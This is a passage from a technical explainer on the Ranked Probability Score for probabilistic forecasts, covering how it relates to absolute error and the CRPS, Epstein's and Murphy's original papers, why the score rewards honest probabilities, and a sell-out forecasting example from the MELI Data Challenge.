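If three orders arrive, the narrow forecast's cumulative probabilities are off by 0.1 at two of the four boundaries and exact at the other two, so its RPS is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The even forecast is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so its RPS is 0.40. If five orders arrive, the narrow forecast is penalized for its confidence and scores 1.82, which is worse than the even forecast's 1.20. Two boundaries account for 1.81 of the 1.82, because the narrow forecast gave a probability of 0.9 to at most three orders and 1 to at most four.

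The two forecasters have the same MAE and the same RMSE in every row, so they also tie on both measures over any series of weeks. Yet one forecaster said five orders were impossible, and the other gave them a one-in-five chance. Which forecaster has the better average RPS depends on how often each number of orders occurs.

Past errors contain some information about uncertainty. Hodson notes that if errors are roughly normal, the RMSE represents their typical size. A user could then treat it as a standard deviation around the next forecast, but this would give every week the same spread. The RMSE also describes how wrong the forecasts have been, not how uncertain the forecaster was, so it would be the same for the narrow forecast and the even one.

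### When one number is enough

MAE and RMSE have some advantages over the RPS. "Our forecasts are off by 4 loaves a day on average" needs no explanation, and the shopkeeper can convert it into flour or money. An RPS of 0.21 has no units, and its size depends on how the forecaster divided the outcomes into categories. MAE and RMSE also work for forecasters who don't state probabilities, and most don't. Short forecasts are also easier to act on. Taggart and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology observe that a community in the path of a flood can use the message "likely 6 to 9 hours from now" far more easily than a graph of cumulative probabilities.

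A single-number forecast is also enough when the user's loss depends only on that number and the outcome. If a missing loaf and a leftover loaf cost the same, the total cost is proportional to the sum of absolute errors, and the MAE is the right measure. If the cost grows with the square of the error, the RMSE is. The bagel baker, who lost far more on a missing bagel than on a leftover one, needed the 618 bagels that cover demand on 93% of days, rather than the mean or the median. Once the baker has this number, the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the decision, and the way to grade the number is to add up $1.40 for each bagel short and 10 cents for each one left over. A café that loses as much on a leftover bagel as on a missing one would want the median of the same distribution, which is 500, and could not work that out from the baker's 618.

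## How is the Ranked Probability Score related to absolute error?

Absolute error is a special case of the RPS. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one category gets an RPS equal to the number of categories by which the forecast missed. This follows from a second formula for the score, which uses distances instead of cumulative probabilities:

$$\text{RPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E|X - X'|$$

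Here y is the number of the observed category, X and X′ are independent random draws from the categories using the forecast's probabilities, and E is the average over all such draws.

### Counting the boundaries between categories

If we number the four rainfall categories from 1 (dry) to 4 (heavy), dry and moderate (category 3) are 3 − 1 = 2 steps apart, with two boundaries between them. The distance between any two categories is the number of boundaries between them, so we can calculate an average distance one boundary at a time.

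Take the boundary just above category k. The draw X falls below it with probability P_k, and O_k is 1 if the outcome is below it and 0 otherwise. The boundary therefore separates the draw from the outcome with probability

$$P_k(1 - O_k) + (1 - P_k)O_k = P_k + O_k - 2P_kO_k$$

Adding this up over all boundaries gives E|X − y|. The same boundary separates two independent draws with probability 2P_k(1 − P_k), since either draw may be the lower one, and these probabilities add up to E|X − X′|. Subtracting half of the second quantity from the first leaves, for each boundary,

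$$P_k + O_k - 2P_kO_k - P_k(1 - P_k) = P_k^2 - 2P_kO_k + O_k = (P_k - O_k)^2$$

The last step holds because O_k is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square. Summing the right-hand side over k gives the RPS.

The rainfall forecast of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 gives the same scores by this route as by the original formula:

| What happened | Expected distance | Credit for spread | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
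| Dry | 1.70 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Light rain | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Moderate rain | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Heavy rain | 1.30 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The expected distance is the average number of steps between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast. For moderate rain it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7. The credit is half the average distance between two draws, and it depends only on the forecast, so it is 0.49 whatever the weather does. A forecaster who spreads the probability more widely earns a larger credit but usually pays for it with a larger expected distance. (Without the credit, forecasters would gain by hiding their uncertainty.)

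### When the forecaster claims to be certain

If a forecast puts all its probability on category x, every draw from it is x. Two draws never differ, so the credit is zero and the RPS is the expected distance, |x − y|. The mean RPS of a series of such forecasts is therefore their MAE, measured in categories.

The RPS of a point forecast depends on how wide the categories are. The bakery's five point forecasts had an MAE of 4 loaves, and their mean RPS is also 4 if each number of loaves is its own category. With the four ranges used earlier (0–9, 10–19, 20–29, and 30 or more), the mean RPS is 0.4. Three of the forecasts fall in the same range as actual sales and score 0. On Tuesday the bakery forecast 20 loaves and sold 19, and on Friday it forecast 30 and sold 20. Both forecasts are one range too high and score 1, though Friday's error was ten times as large.

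The RPS of a point forecast grows in proportion to the number of categories the forecast misses by. Missing by four categories instead of one multiplies the RPS by 4 and the squared error by 16. The original RPS formula squares the differences between cumulative probabilities, but for a point forecast each difference is 0 or 1 in size, so squaring doesn't change its size.

Squaring does matter when a forecast spreads probability across categories. Suppose a forecaster gives probability w to a category d steps from the outcome and the rest to the correct category. The gap is w at each of d boundaries, so the RPS is w²d. The score grows in proportion to the distance, but with the square of the misplaced probability. For a category two steps away, doubling the misplaced probability from 0.3 to 0.6 quadruples the RPS from 0.18 to 0.72.

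### Other distances give other scores

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* places the RPS in a family of scores that all have the form "expected distance minus half the average distance between two draws". They differ in how they measure distance. For the rainfall forecast, when moderate rain falls:

| Distance between two categories | Expected distance | Credit | Score | What the score is |
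|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if they differ, 0 if not | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Half of Brier's original score |
| Number of steps | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | RPS |
| Number of steps, squared | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | Squared error of the mean |

The Brier score ignores order because it treats all wrong categories as equally far away, as the first row shows. In the last row, where the distances are squared, the credit equals the variance of the forecast. Subtracting it leaves a score that depends only on the forecast's mean category, 2.7, whose squared error is (2.7 − 3)² = 0.09. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) obtain the same result for continuous quantities in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

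*A Kernel Score Perspective* disputes the common description of the CRPS as a general form of absolute error, because the RPS and CRPS behave more like squared error in some respects, such as when forecasts are combined. Suppose one baker is certain of two wedding-cake orders next week and another is certain of four. A combined forecast that gives each number a probability of one half will have an RPS 0.5 lower than the average of the two bakers' scores, however many orders arrive. Similarly, averaging the two numbers to get 3 always gives a squared error 1 lower than the bakers' average. Under absolute error, the improvement depends on the outcome. Forecasting 3 gives an error one order lower than the bakers' average if three orders arrive, and no improvement otherwise.

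The link between the RPS and absolute error is exact for forecasts that put all their probability on one category, but it is a poor guide to how the RPS scores other forecasts.

### What a forecaster gains by admitting ignorance

Suppose that any number of cake orders from one to five is equally likely. The best point forecast is 3, which misses by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 in the five cases, so its average RPS is 1.2. The even forecast, with 0.2 on each number, has an average expected distance of 1.6 from the outcome, minus a credit of 0.8 for its spread, so its average RPS is 0.8. Both forecasts use the same information, but the even forecast's score is a third lower, and therefore better, because it expresses the uncertainty about the orders.

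A forecaster who picked one of the five numbers at random each week and claimed to be certain of it would have an average score of 1.6. The forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the five numbers has the same expected distance but a lower score, because the Ranked Probability Score subtracts a credit for that spread.

*Stochastic Predictive Analytics for Stocks in the Newsvendor Problem*, by Pedro Pury of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, works out the same comparison for the day on which a shop's stock of a product runs out. Suppose that this is equally likely to happen at any time in a period of d days. Two random moments in the period are d/3 apart on average, and a random moment is d/4 from the middle. These are the average scores, in days:

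| Forecast | Average score | In a 31-day month |
|---|---|---|
| A random day, with certainty | d/3 | 10.3 |
| The middle day, with certainty | d/4 | 7.75 |
| An even distribution | d/3 − d/6 = d/6 | 5.2 |

A forecaster who names a single day would need to miss by no more than 5.2 days on average to score as well as someone who admits to having no idea. Pury concludes that a vague forecast is worth more than a precise one that is right only by luck.

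### Predicting when a product sells out

Pury became interested in the question through the MELI Data Challenge, a competition that MercadoLibre, the largest online marketplace in Latin America, ran from July to September 2021. The company gave participants two months of daily sales for 660,916 products and each product's stock at the start of April, and asked for the probability that the stock would run out on each day of April. The organisers ranked participants by mean RPS, and the winner scored 3.71.

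In *The Inventory Day*, a talk subtitled "how not to win the MELI Data Challenge 2021", Pury (2022), who had not entered the competition, describes an attempt to do the task without machine learning. The method uses only a product's recent sales and its stock. For example, one smartphone accessory sold nothing on 17 of the 28 days in February, one unit on 7 days and two units on 4. If the shop has one unit left and each day's sales are independent, the chance that the unit is still there is 17/28, or 0.61, after one day and 0.61², or 0.37, after two. The chance that the product has sold out is therefore 0.39 by the end of the first day and 0.63 by the end of the second. For larger stocks, the method updates the probability of each stock level day by day.

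MercadoLibre never released the April sales, so Pury used February's sales to make forecasts and March's to test them. Each day in March with a sale was a test case. The accessory sold its first unit of the month on 2 March and two more on 3 March, so a stock of one would have run out on 2 March and a stock of three on 3 March. The 495,353 products gave about 4.8 million test cases.

| Forecast | Mean RPS, all cases | Mean RPS, selected cases |
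|---|---|---|
| Even distribution (calculated) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Poisson distribution of daily sales | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| February's sales frequencies | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Distribution chosen for each product | 4.8 | 4.2 |

The best model chose a distribution for each product by comparing the variance of its daily sales with their mean. It scored 4.8, only slightly better than a forecast based solely on the fact that the stock would run out in March. The model did better on products with more data. Among those that sold on more than four days in February, the mean score was consistently below 5.2.

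The Poisson model did worse than the even distribution. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but in 77% of the test cases the variance of February's sales was greater than their mean. The model's sell-out dates were therefore probably too narrowly spread, so its credit would have been too small for its actual errors.

The last column includes only the cases, about two thirds of the total, in which a model gave the stock at least a 50% chance of running out by the end of March. Every test case sold out in March, so this removes many of the cases in which a model was badly wrong. The 5.2 in that column is still the theoretical figure for evenly spread sell-out dates, and an even forecast might score differently on the selected cases. It would average 2.6 if every product sold out in mid-month and 10.3 if they all sold out on the first or last day.

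The winner's 3.71 can't be compared directly with 4.8 because the two scores come from different tests. Participants had two months of sales to learn from, and Pury's models had one. Participants could also use product descriptions, which might help with an item that had hardly sold before. They forecast April, with one given stock level per product. Pury forecast March and tested each product once for every day on which it sold, so a product with 20 selling days counts 20 times as much in Pury's average as a product with one. The length of the month makes little difference, since an even distribution averages 5.0 over 30 days and 5.2 over 31. A fair test would have both methods forecast the same cases from the same data. Pury says in the talk that the method isn't good enough to win, because it can't predict anything for products without past sales.

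### Is it fair to compare MAE with CRPS?

The distance formula also holds for the CRPS, with amounts in place of category numbers, so the CRPS of a single-valued forecast is its absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the CRPS as "a direct way of comparing deterministic and probabilistic forecasts". Researchers now routinely make this comparison. *RainAtlas* (2026), a dataset for testing models that add local detail to coarse rainfall maps, compares the MAE of models that produce one map with the CRPS of models that produce many. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a continuously updated test of general-purpose forecasting models, treats a single-valued forecast as a distribution with all its probability on one value and scores it with the same program as the other forecasts.

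This comparison is fair for judging which forecast is more useful as it stands, because decisions often depend on the spread. But it can give the wrong answer about which system has more information about the future, which is how people often use it.

Suppose two bakers forecast daily sales. Their errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 10 loaves for the first baker and 14 for the second. Each baker's MAE is then 0.80 times the standard deviation, and the mean CRPS is 0.56 times the standard deviation if the baker states the forecast distribution correctly.

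| Baker | MAE of the median | Mean CRPS of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| First (standard deviation 10) | 7.98 | 5.64 |
| Second (standard deviation 14) | 11.17 | 7.90 |

If the first baker gives only single numbers and the second gives distributions, the second looks slightly better, with a CRPS of 7.90 against the first baker's MAE of 7.98. But the first baker does better when both are scored by MAE or both by CRPS. With normal distributions, the second baker can win the mixed comparison with a standard deviation up to 41% larger than the first baker's.

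The advantage depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If one category has a 90% chance and its neighbour 10%, the best point forecast scores 0.10 on average and the correct distribution 0.09, so the gain is small. Stating the correct distribution can at most halve the average score. The correct distribution's average score is half the average distance between two random draws from it. That distance is at least the median's MAE, because a random draw can't be a better guess than the median on average. A mean CRPS less than half of another system's MAE must therefore reflect something besides the credit for spread, provided that both systems forecast the same cases.

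If the point forecasts score better, the probabilistic system did worse despite having an advantage. Either its forecasts were further from the outcomes or its uncertainty estimates were wrong.

*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) estimates the credit from the distances between different runs of the same model. A single run has no other run to differ from, so the study drops the credit and uses the absolute error. This treats the run as a certain forecast, though it may be just one draw from a wide range of possible results. A single random draw is a worse point forecast than the median, as the averages of 1.6 and 1.2 in the cake example showed.

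### Comparing like with like

One remedy is to compare all systems by MAE, using the median of each predictive distribution because the median is the best point forecast under MAE. The two bakers then score 7.98 and 11.17, which correctly shows that the first has a better idea of where sales will fall. But this comparison does not measure how well the second baker judged the uncertainty. A baker who stated a standard deviation of 1 loaf around the same medians would also score 11.17. *FinStressTS* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial financial data, reports the two kinds of forecast separately, with a scaled MAE for point forecasters and the CRPS for probabilistic ones.

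Another remedy is to turn the point forecasts into distributions. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) do this in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* to compare AI-based weather models with physics-based ones. They take a model's past forecasts and the weather that followed, and find the distributions with the lowest possible mean CRPS, provided that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution. They call that lowest value the potential CRPS.

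They tested it on 10,000 simulated cases in which four forecasters had the same information but reported it differently:

| What the forecaster reports | RMSE | MAE | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 3.52 |
| The mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| The median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| A level exceeded 10% of the time | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

Again, the forecaster with the lowest RMSE is not the one with the lowest MAE, while the potential CRPS is the same for all four. A mixed comparison would have given a probabilistic rival with the same information an advantage of 1.48, the difference between the median's MAE of 5.00 and the potential CRPS of 3.52.

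The method also gave plausible results on real forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues compared the potential CRPS of ECMWF's main single forecast with the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of model runs that together give probabilities. The two scores were close for air pressure, temperature and wind speed. The converted single forecast looked slightly too good one day ahead and somewhat too poor at seven to ten days, when the ensemble has more information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same conversion with a weighted CRPS that emphasises extreme weather.

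The score is only "potential" because the method fits the distributions to the same outcomes that it then uses for grading. It needs hundreds of cases, and it does not penalise any error that a user could correct by relabelling the forecasts. A baker whose forecasts were always exactly 50 loaves too high would get a potential CRPS of zero and an MAE of 50. Gneiting and colleagues still prefer to announce the measure in advance where possible, and recommend the potential CRPS for comparisons in which announcing it would favour some competitors.

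## What did Epstein propose, and what did Murphy add?

The score Epstein published in 1969 is closer to the distance formula than to the cumulative one. His paper in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*, *A Scoring System for Probability Forecasts of Ranked Categories*, dealt with ordered categories, such as four ranges of temperature. The Brier score ignores the order of such categories.

Ignoring the order can do more harm than producing ties. Suppose that moderate rain falls after these two forecasts:

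| Forecast | Dry | Light | Moderate (occurred) | Heavy | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Forecast F is the same as forecast E, except that half of the misplaced probability is further from what happened. This change improves the Brier score but worsens the RPS.

### Epstein's formula

*Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, a later paper on educational testing, reproduces Epstein's formula. If p_i is the probability of category i, P_k the cumulative probability and j the category that occurred, the score is

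$$S_j = \frac{3}{2} - \frac{1}{2(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left[P_k^2 + (1-P_k)^2\right] - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|i-j|\,p_i$$

The last sum is the expected distance between the forecast and the outcome. The sum in the middle measures how confident the forecast is. Each of its terms is 1 if the forecaster is certain which side of the boundary the outcome will fall on, and 0.5 if they think both sides are equally likely. The formula subtracts both sums, so it penalises both distance and confidence. A confident forecaster can still get the top score of 1 by being right, because the constant 3/2 offsets the deduction for confidence.

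The rainfall forecast has cumulative probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, so the terms of the middle sum are 0.82, 0.52 and 0.68, which add up to 2.02. If moderate rain falls, the expected distance is 0.7. Epstein's score is therefore 1.5 − 2.02/6 − 0.7/3 = 0.93. The normalised RPS was 0.07, so the two scores add up to 1.

They always do. Each term of the middle sum can be rewritten as

$$P_k^2 + (1-P_k)^2 = 1 - 2P_k(1-P_k)$$

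There are K−1 such terms, so the ones add up to K−1, and dividing by 2(K−1) turns them into ½. Subtracting that from 3/2 leaves 1:

$$S_j = 1 - \frac{1}{K-1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K}|i-j|\,p_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}P_k(1-P_k)\right]$$

The bracket contains the expected distance minus the credit for spread, which is the RPS by the distance formula. Hence

$$S_j = 1 - \frac{\text{RPS}}{K-1}$$

For a given set of categories, Epstein's version and the modern one therefore always rank forecasters the same way.

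*Model Criticism* points out that the penalty grows linearly with distance, and infers that the categories form an interval scale, with equal steps between them. With four categories, a forecaster who claims certainty loses a third of a point for missing by one category and two thirds for missing by two.

### A decision problem that leads to the score

Epstein derived the score from a decision problem about the costs and losses of people who use forecasts. The problem below is of the same kind, though it may not be Epstein's own, and it shows why the score squares the gaps.

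Suppose each boundary between rainfall categories matters to a different group of farmers. A farmer loses $1,000 if rainfall goes beyond their group's boundary, unless they have paid for protection. The price of protection is spread evenly across farmers between $0 and $1,000. Farmers buy protection if it costs less than their expected loss without it. For example, if the forecast gives a 60% chance of more than light rain, farmers in the group for that boundary buy protection if it costs them less than $600.

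Now suppose that moderate rain falls. The table compares what the farmers paid or lost with what they would have paid had they known the weather in advance:

| Rain beyond | Forecast probability | Did it happen? | Who chose wrongly | Avoidable cost per farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | Yes | Those with prices above $900, who did not buy | $5 |
| Light | 0.6 | Yes | Those with prices above $600, who did not buy | $80 |
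| Moderate | 0.2 | No | Those with prices below $200, who bought | $20 |

In the middle row, 40% of the farmers chose wrongly. Protection would have cost them $800 on average and they lost $1,000, so the mistake cost them $200 on average. Averaged over all the farmers, that is $80.

In general, if the gap between forecast and observed cumulative probability is g, a share g of the farmers choose wrongly, and their average mistake costs g/2 of the possible loss, so the avoidable cost is g²/2. The cost grows with the square of the gap because a larger gap means both more mistakes and a higher average cost per mistake. The three amounts add up to $105, or 0.105 of the possible loss, which is half the RPS of 0.21.

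This result depends on the assumptions about costs and losses. If protection cost every farmer $500, all would have made the right choice at all three boundaries, since 0.9 and 0.6 are above one half and 0.2 is below it. The avoidable cost would be zero, so a bolder forecast could not have helped anyone. The result also requires equal losses. If heavy rain destroyed crops worth $10,000 and the price of protection rose in proportion, the last boundary should get ten times the weight of the others. The plain RPS therefore suits a forecaster who serves many people with different and unknown costs better than one who serves a single client with known costs.

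### Murphy's comparison with the Brier score

Murphy's first paper on the subject, *On the "Ranked Probability Score"* (1969), was printed directly after Epstein's. It was about whether forecasters get the best expected RPS by reporting the probabilities they believe, which they do.

In 1970 Murphy compared the RPS with the Brier score, looking at their ranges and at the scores of certain and uniform forecasts. The two formulas give these values for four categories, using Brier's original version and the plain RPS:

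| Forecast | What happened | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Certain | Wrong by one category | 2 | 1 |
| Certain | Wrong by three categories | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 on each category | Dry or heavy rain | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.25 on each category | Light or moderate rain | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 on dry, 0.5 on heavy rain | Dry or heavy rain | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 on dry, 0.5 on heavy rain | Light or moderate rain | 1.50 | 0.75 |

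The Brier score's maximum stays at 2 however many categories there are, whereas the maximum RPS rises with their number.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives every category the same probability gets 0.75 whatever happens. Under the RPS, the same forecaster does more than twice as badly when the outcome is at one end of the scale as when it is in the middle, because the middle categories are closer on average to all the others. The average RPS of these even forecasts therefore depends on how often extremes occurred, so anyone using them as a benchmark should calculate their score from the actual outcomes.

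A forecaster would have to put half the probability on dry and half on heavy rain to get the same RPS in any weather. The gap at every boundary would then be 0.5. This is a strange forecast because it rules out light and moderate rain.

Decades later, Robert Winkler, a decision theorist who had worked with Murphy, took up the choice of baseline with two co-authors. In *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, they observe that the usual scoring rules measure probabilities against a default baseline, and they construct strictly proper rules that account for the order of the categories and allow other baselines.

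### Two meanings of "closer"

Murphy also considered how to define distance, which is harder for whole distributions than for single categories because a forecast can be closer to the outcome in one respect and further away in another.

By one definition, a forecast is closer than another if its gap is smaller at one or more boundaries and no larger at any other. E (with gaps of 0, 0.6 and 0) is therefore closer to moderate rain than F (0.3, 0.6 and 0). The RPS always agrees with this definition because it adds up the squares of these gaps, but the Brier score doesn't always agree, as E and F showed.

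Another definition counts the probability within a given number of steps of the outcome, on both sides together. Here the RPS can disagree. Suppose again that moderate rain falls:

| Forecast | Dry | Light | Moderate (occurred) | Heavy | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| H | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

G gave a higher probability to what happened, and both forecasts put the rest of their probability one step away. G is therefore closer by the second definition, yet H has the better RPS. G has a single error of 0.3 at one boundary, which counts as 0.3² = 0.09, while H has two errors of 0.2, which count as 0.04 each, or 0.08 in total. Neither forecast is closer by the boundary definition, because G has the smaller gap at one boundary and H has the smaller gap at another.

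So calling the RPS "sensitive to distance" is correct only with the boundary definition in mind. (Whether a score should be sensitive to distance at all is a separate question, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* disputes it.)

Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein extended this work in 1970 with *A Family of Strictly Proper Scoring Rules Which Are Sensitive to Distance*. Murphy returned to the subject in 1971 with *A Note on the Ranked Probability Score*, which later authors often cite alongside Epstein's paper.

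### A threshold the forecaster doesn't know

James Matheson and Winkler came to the RPS from a different problem, which was how to pay people so as to encourage them to reveal their honest beliefs about a continuous quantity. Scoring rules for this already existed, but *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (Matheson and Winkler, 1973) called them "somewhat deficient". The logarithmic rule, for example, uses only the probability density at the value that occurred. If 3.5 mm of rain falls, the score doesn't depend on whether the forecaster thought 3.4 mm likely or impossible.

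They started from a yes-or-no question: will the quantity be at most some threshold u? The forecaster states the probability that it will, and a strictly proper score for two outcomes makes the honest answer the best one. If the forecaster doesn't know which threshold the experimenter will choose, the only safe course is to answer honestly for every threshold, which means reporting the whole distribution.

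The experimenter could then draw one threshold at random and pay according to the score there. If the rainfall forecaster were scored at a randomly chosen one of the three boundaries and moderate rain fell, the expected score would be 0.07, which is the normalised RPS. Matheson and Winkler preferred to pay according to the average score over all thresholds, which gives the same incentive without making the payment depend on a random draw.

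If Matheson and Winkler's average uses squared error and weights every threshold equally, it becomes the integral now called the CRPS, but with a minus sign because they treated the score as a payment. They noted that a colleague named Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different method. If the thresholds are instead a few separate points with equal weights, the result is equivalent to the RPS, for which they cite Epstein, Murphy and Staël von Holstein.

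The weights need not be equal, and extra weight on high thresholds should encourage the forecaster to think harder about heavy rain. Some scores need unequal weights. The logarithmic score, for example, may add up to infinity over an unlimited range of thresholds, but weights that shrink towards the ends of the range can keep the total finite. Any strictly proper score for two outcomes can therefore produce a family of scores for ordered categories or continuous quantities, one for each choice of weights.

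Matheson and Winkler published *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* in *Management Science* in 1976. Waghmare and Ziegel cite it as the source of the CRPS.

The 1973 report also describes a second way to build scores. The experimenter fixes a probability z and asks for the amount that the outcome has probability z of not exceeding, rather than fixing an amount and asking for its probability. The example is a newsboy deciding how many papers to order, the same problem faced by the bagel baker, who needed the amount for z = 0.93. Averaging the scores over all values of z again gives a score for the whole distribution, and an experimenter concerned about extremes can give more weight to values of z near 0 and 1.

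Matheson and Winkler call the two families "completely different" because one starts from amounts and the other from probabilities, but both lead to the CRPS. If each missing unit costs z and each leftover unit costs 1 − z, and every z counts equally, the average cost is exactly half the CRPS. For the earlier forecast in which every amount from 0 to 10 mm was equally likely, the average cost when 3.5 mm of rain falls is 0.529 mm, half the CRPS of 1.058 mm.

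## Why does the score reward honest probabilities?

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if doing so always makes their expected score worse. Murphy showed in 1969 that the RPS is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea back to at least Good's 1952 paper.

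Propriety matters even for computer models, which don't deliberately misreport their probabilities. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, consider using a forecast's own probabilities to calculate the expected scores of that forecast and a rival. Under an improper score, the rival's expected score may be better. A weather service that chose models by such a score could then reject a model whose probabilities were exactly right. The defect is in the formula, so one can check for it before collecting any data.

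### The proof, one boundary at a time

Let Q_k be the probability that the forecaster privately gives to category k or lower, and P_k the probability they report. With probability Q_k the outcome falls at or below the boundary, and the gap is 1 − P_k. Otherwise the gap is P_k. The expected squared gap is therefore

$$Q_k(1-P_k)^2 + (1-Q_k)P_k^2 = (P_k - Q_k)^2 + Q_k(1-Q_k)$$

The last term does not contain P_k, so the forecaster can't change it. The term before it is zero if P_k equals Q_k and positive otherwise. The RPS sums the squared differences over all boundaries, so its expected value is lowest when the reported cumulative probability matches the forecaster's belief at every boundary. Only one forecast matches at every boundary, because the cumulative probabilities determine the probability of each category.

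If Q_k is the true probability rather than a belief, the same formula gives the long-run average score. The first term is the penalty for forecasting the wrong probabilities, and the second is uncertainty that even a perfect forecast can't remove. This uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25 per boundary, when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, lists the same two terms for the CRPS, with integrals instead of sums.

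Recall the bakery that receives between one and five orders for wedding cakes each week. The narrow forecast gave probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, and the even forecast gave 0.2 to each number. Suppose that all five numbers are in fact equally likely:

| Boundary | True Q_k | Narrow forecast's P_k | Cost of being wrong | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 order | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
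| Above 2 orders | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Above 3 orders | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Above 4 orders | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The even forecast is correct, so its average score is 0.80. The narrow forecast's average score is 0.80 + 0.26 = 1.06, although both forecasts have the same MAE and RMSE.

This advantage exists only on average, and the narrow forecast still scores better in any week with three orders. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) argue in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction* that one can't judge a single probability forecast except in extreme cases, such as an outcome far outside the predicted range.

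If the narrow forecast were the correct one, it would average 0.18 and the even forecast 0.44. The difference is again 0.26, because (P_k − Q_k)² stays the same when the two probabilities are swapped. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* calls this symmetry an appealing feature of the family of scores that includes the RPS. The logarithmic score lacks it. Using the even forecast when the narrow one is correct worsens the average logarithmic score by 0.97, but the opposite mistake worsens it by an infinite amount, because the narrow forecast gives no probability to one or five orders.

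### A plausible score that fails

Without the credit for spread, the score would be just the forecast's expected distance from the outcome, and it would reward false certainty. If all five numbers of orders are equally likely, the honest even forecast has an average expected distance of 1.6, while a forecast that claims certainty of three orders averages 1.2, which would be the better score.

This is because the expected distance is a weighted average of each category's average distance from the outcome, with the forecast's probabilities as the weights. It is lowest when all the weight is on the category with the smallest average distance, which is the median. Leutbecher (2015) shows the same effect with two categories in *Ensemble Verification II*, a set of training slides for ECMWF. In his example, an event has a true probability of 0.4, and forecasts are scored by the absolute gap between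 probability and outcome. An honest forecast of 0.4 has an average gap of 0.48, while a forecast of 0 has an average gap of 0.40.

Squaring the distances does not help. Bröcker and Smith show that the expected squared distance from the outcome also favours forecasts that are too narrow. These are the averages for the cake orders:

| Score | Honest even forecast | False certainty of 3 orders |
|---|---|---|
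| Expected distance | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected squared distance | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| RPS | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The RPS avoids the problem by subtracting half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. Subtracting the full distance would create the opposite problem, because the best report at each boundary would be ¼ + Q_k/2, which is closer to one half than the honest Q_k. A forecaster who believed in the even distribution would do best to report 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35, exaggerating the chance of extremes.

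Some scores, such as the squared error of the forecast's mean, are proper but not strictly proper. Under that score, an honest forecast gets the best expected score, but so does any other forecast with the same mean. A baker who gave one order and five orders a probability of one half each would therefore tie with the even forecast. Under the RPS, this baker would average 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the even forecast.

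### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor average score can mean that a forecaster knows little, or that they know a lot but express it badly. In 1973, Murphy built on earlier work by Sanders and published a way to separate the two for the Brier score, which also works for the RPS. Suppose a forecaster uses only two different forecasts over 100 days, a "dry" one on 50 days and a "wet" one on the other 50. The three probabilities in each cell are for no rain, light rain and heavy rain.

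| Forecast | Probabilities given | What happened | Forecast P_1, P_2 | Observed P_1, P_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dry" | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.9, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.9 |
| "Wet" | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5 |
| All days | | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | | 0.4, 0.7 |

Reliability compares the forecasts with what happened when the forecaster used them. Talagrand and colleagues give the example that temperatures should fall below freezing on 30% of the occasions when the forecast probability of this is 30%. Here the "dry" forecast has gaps of 0.3 and 0.1, and the "wet" one has gaps of 0.1 and 0.3. The squared gaps add up to 0.10 in both cases, so the reliability term is 0.10. (Confusingly, a high reliability term means that the forecasts are unreliable. Some authors call it miscalibration.)

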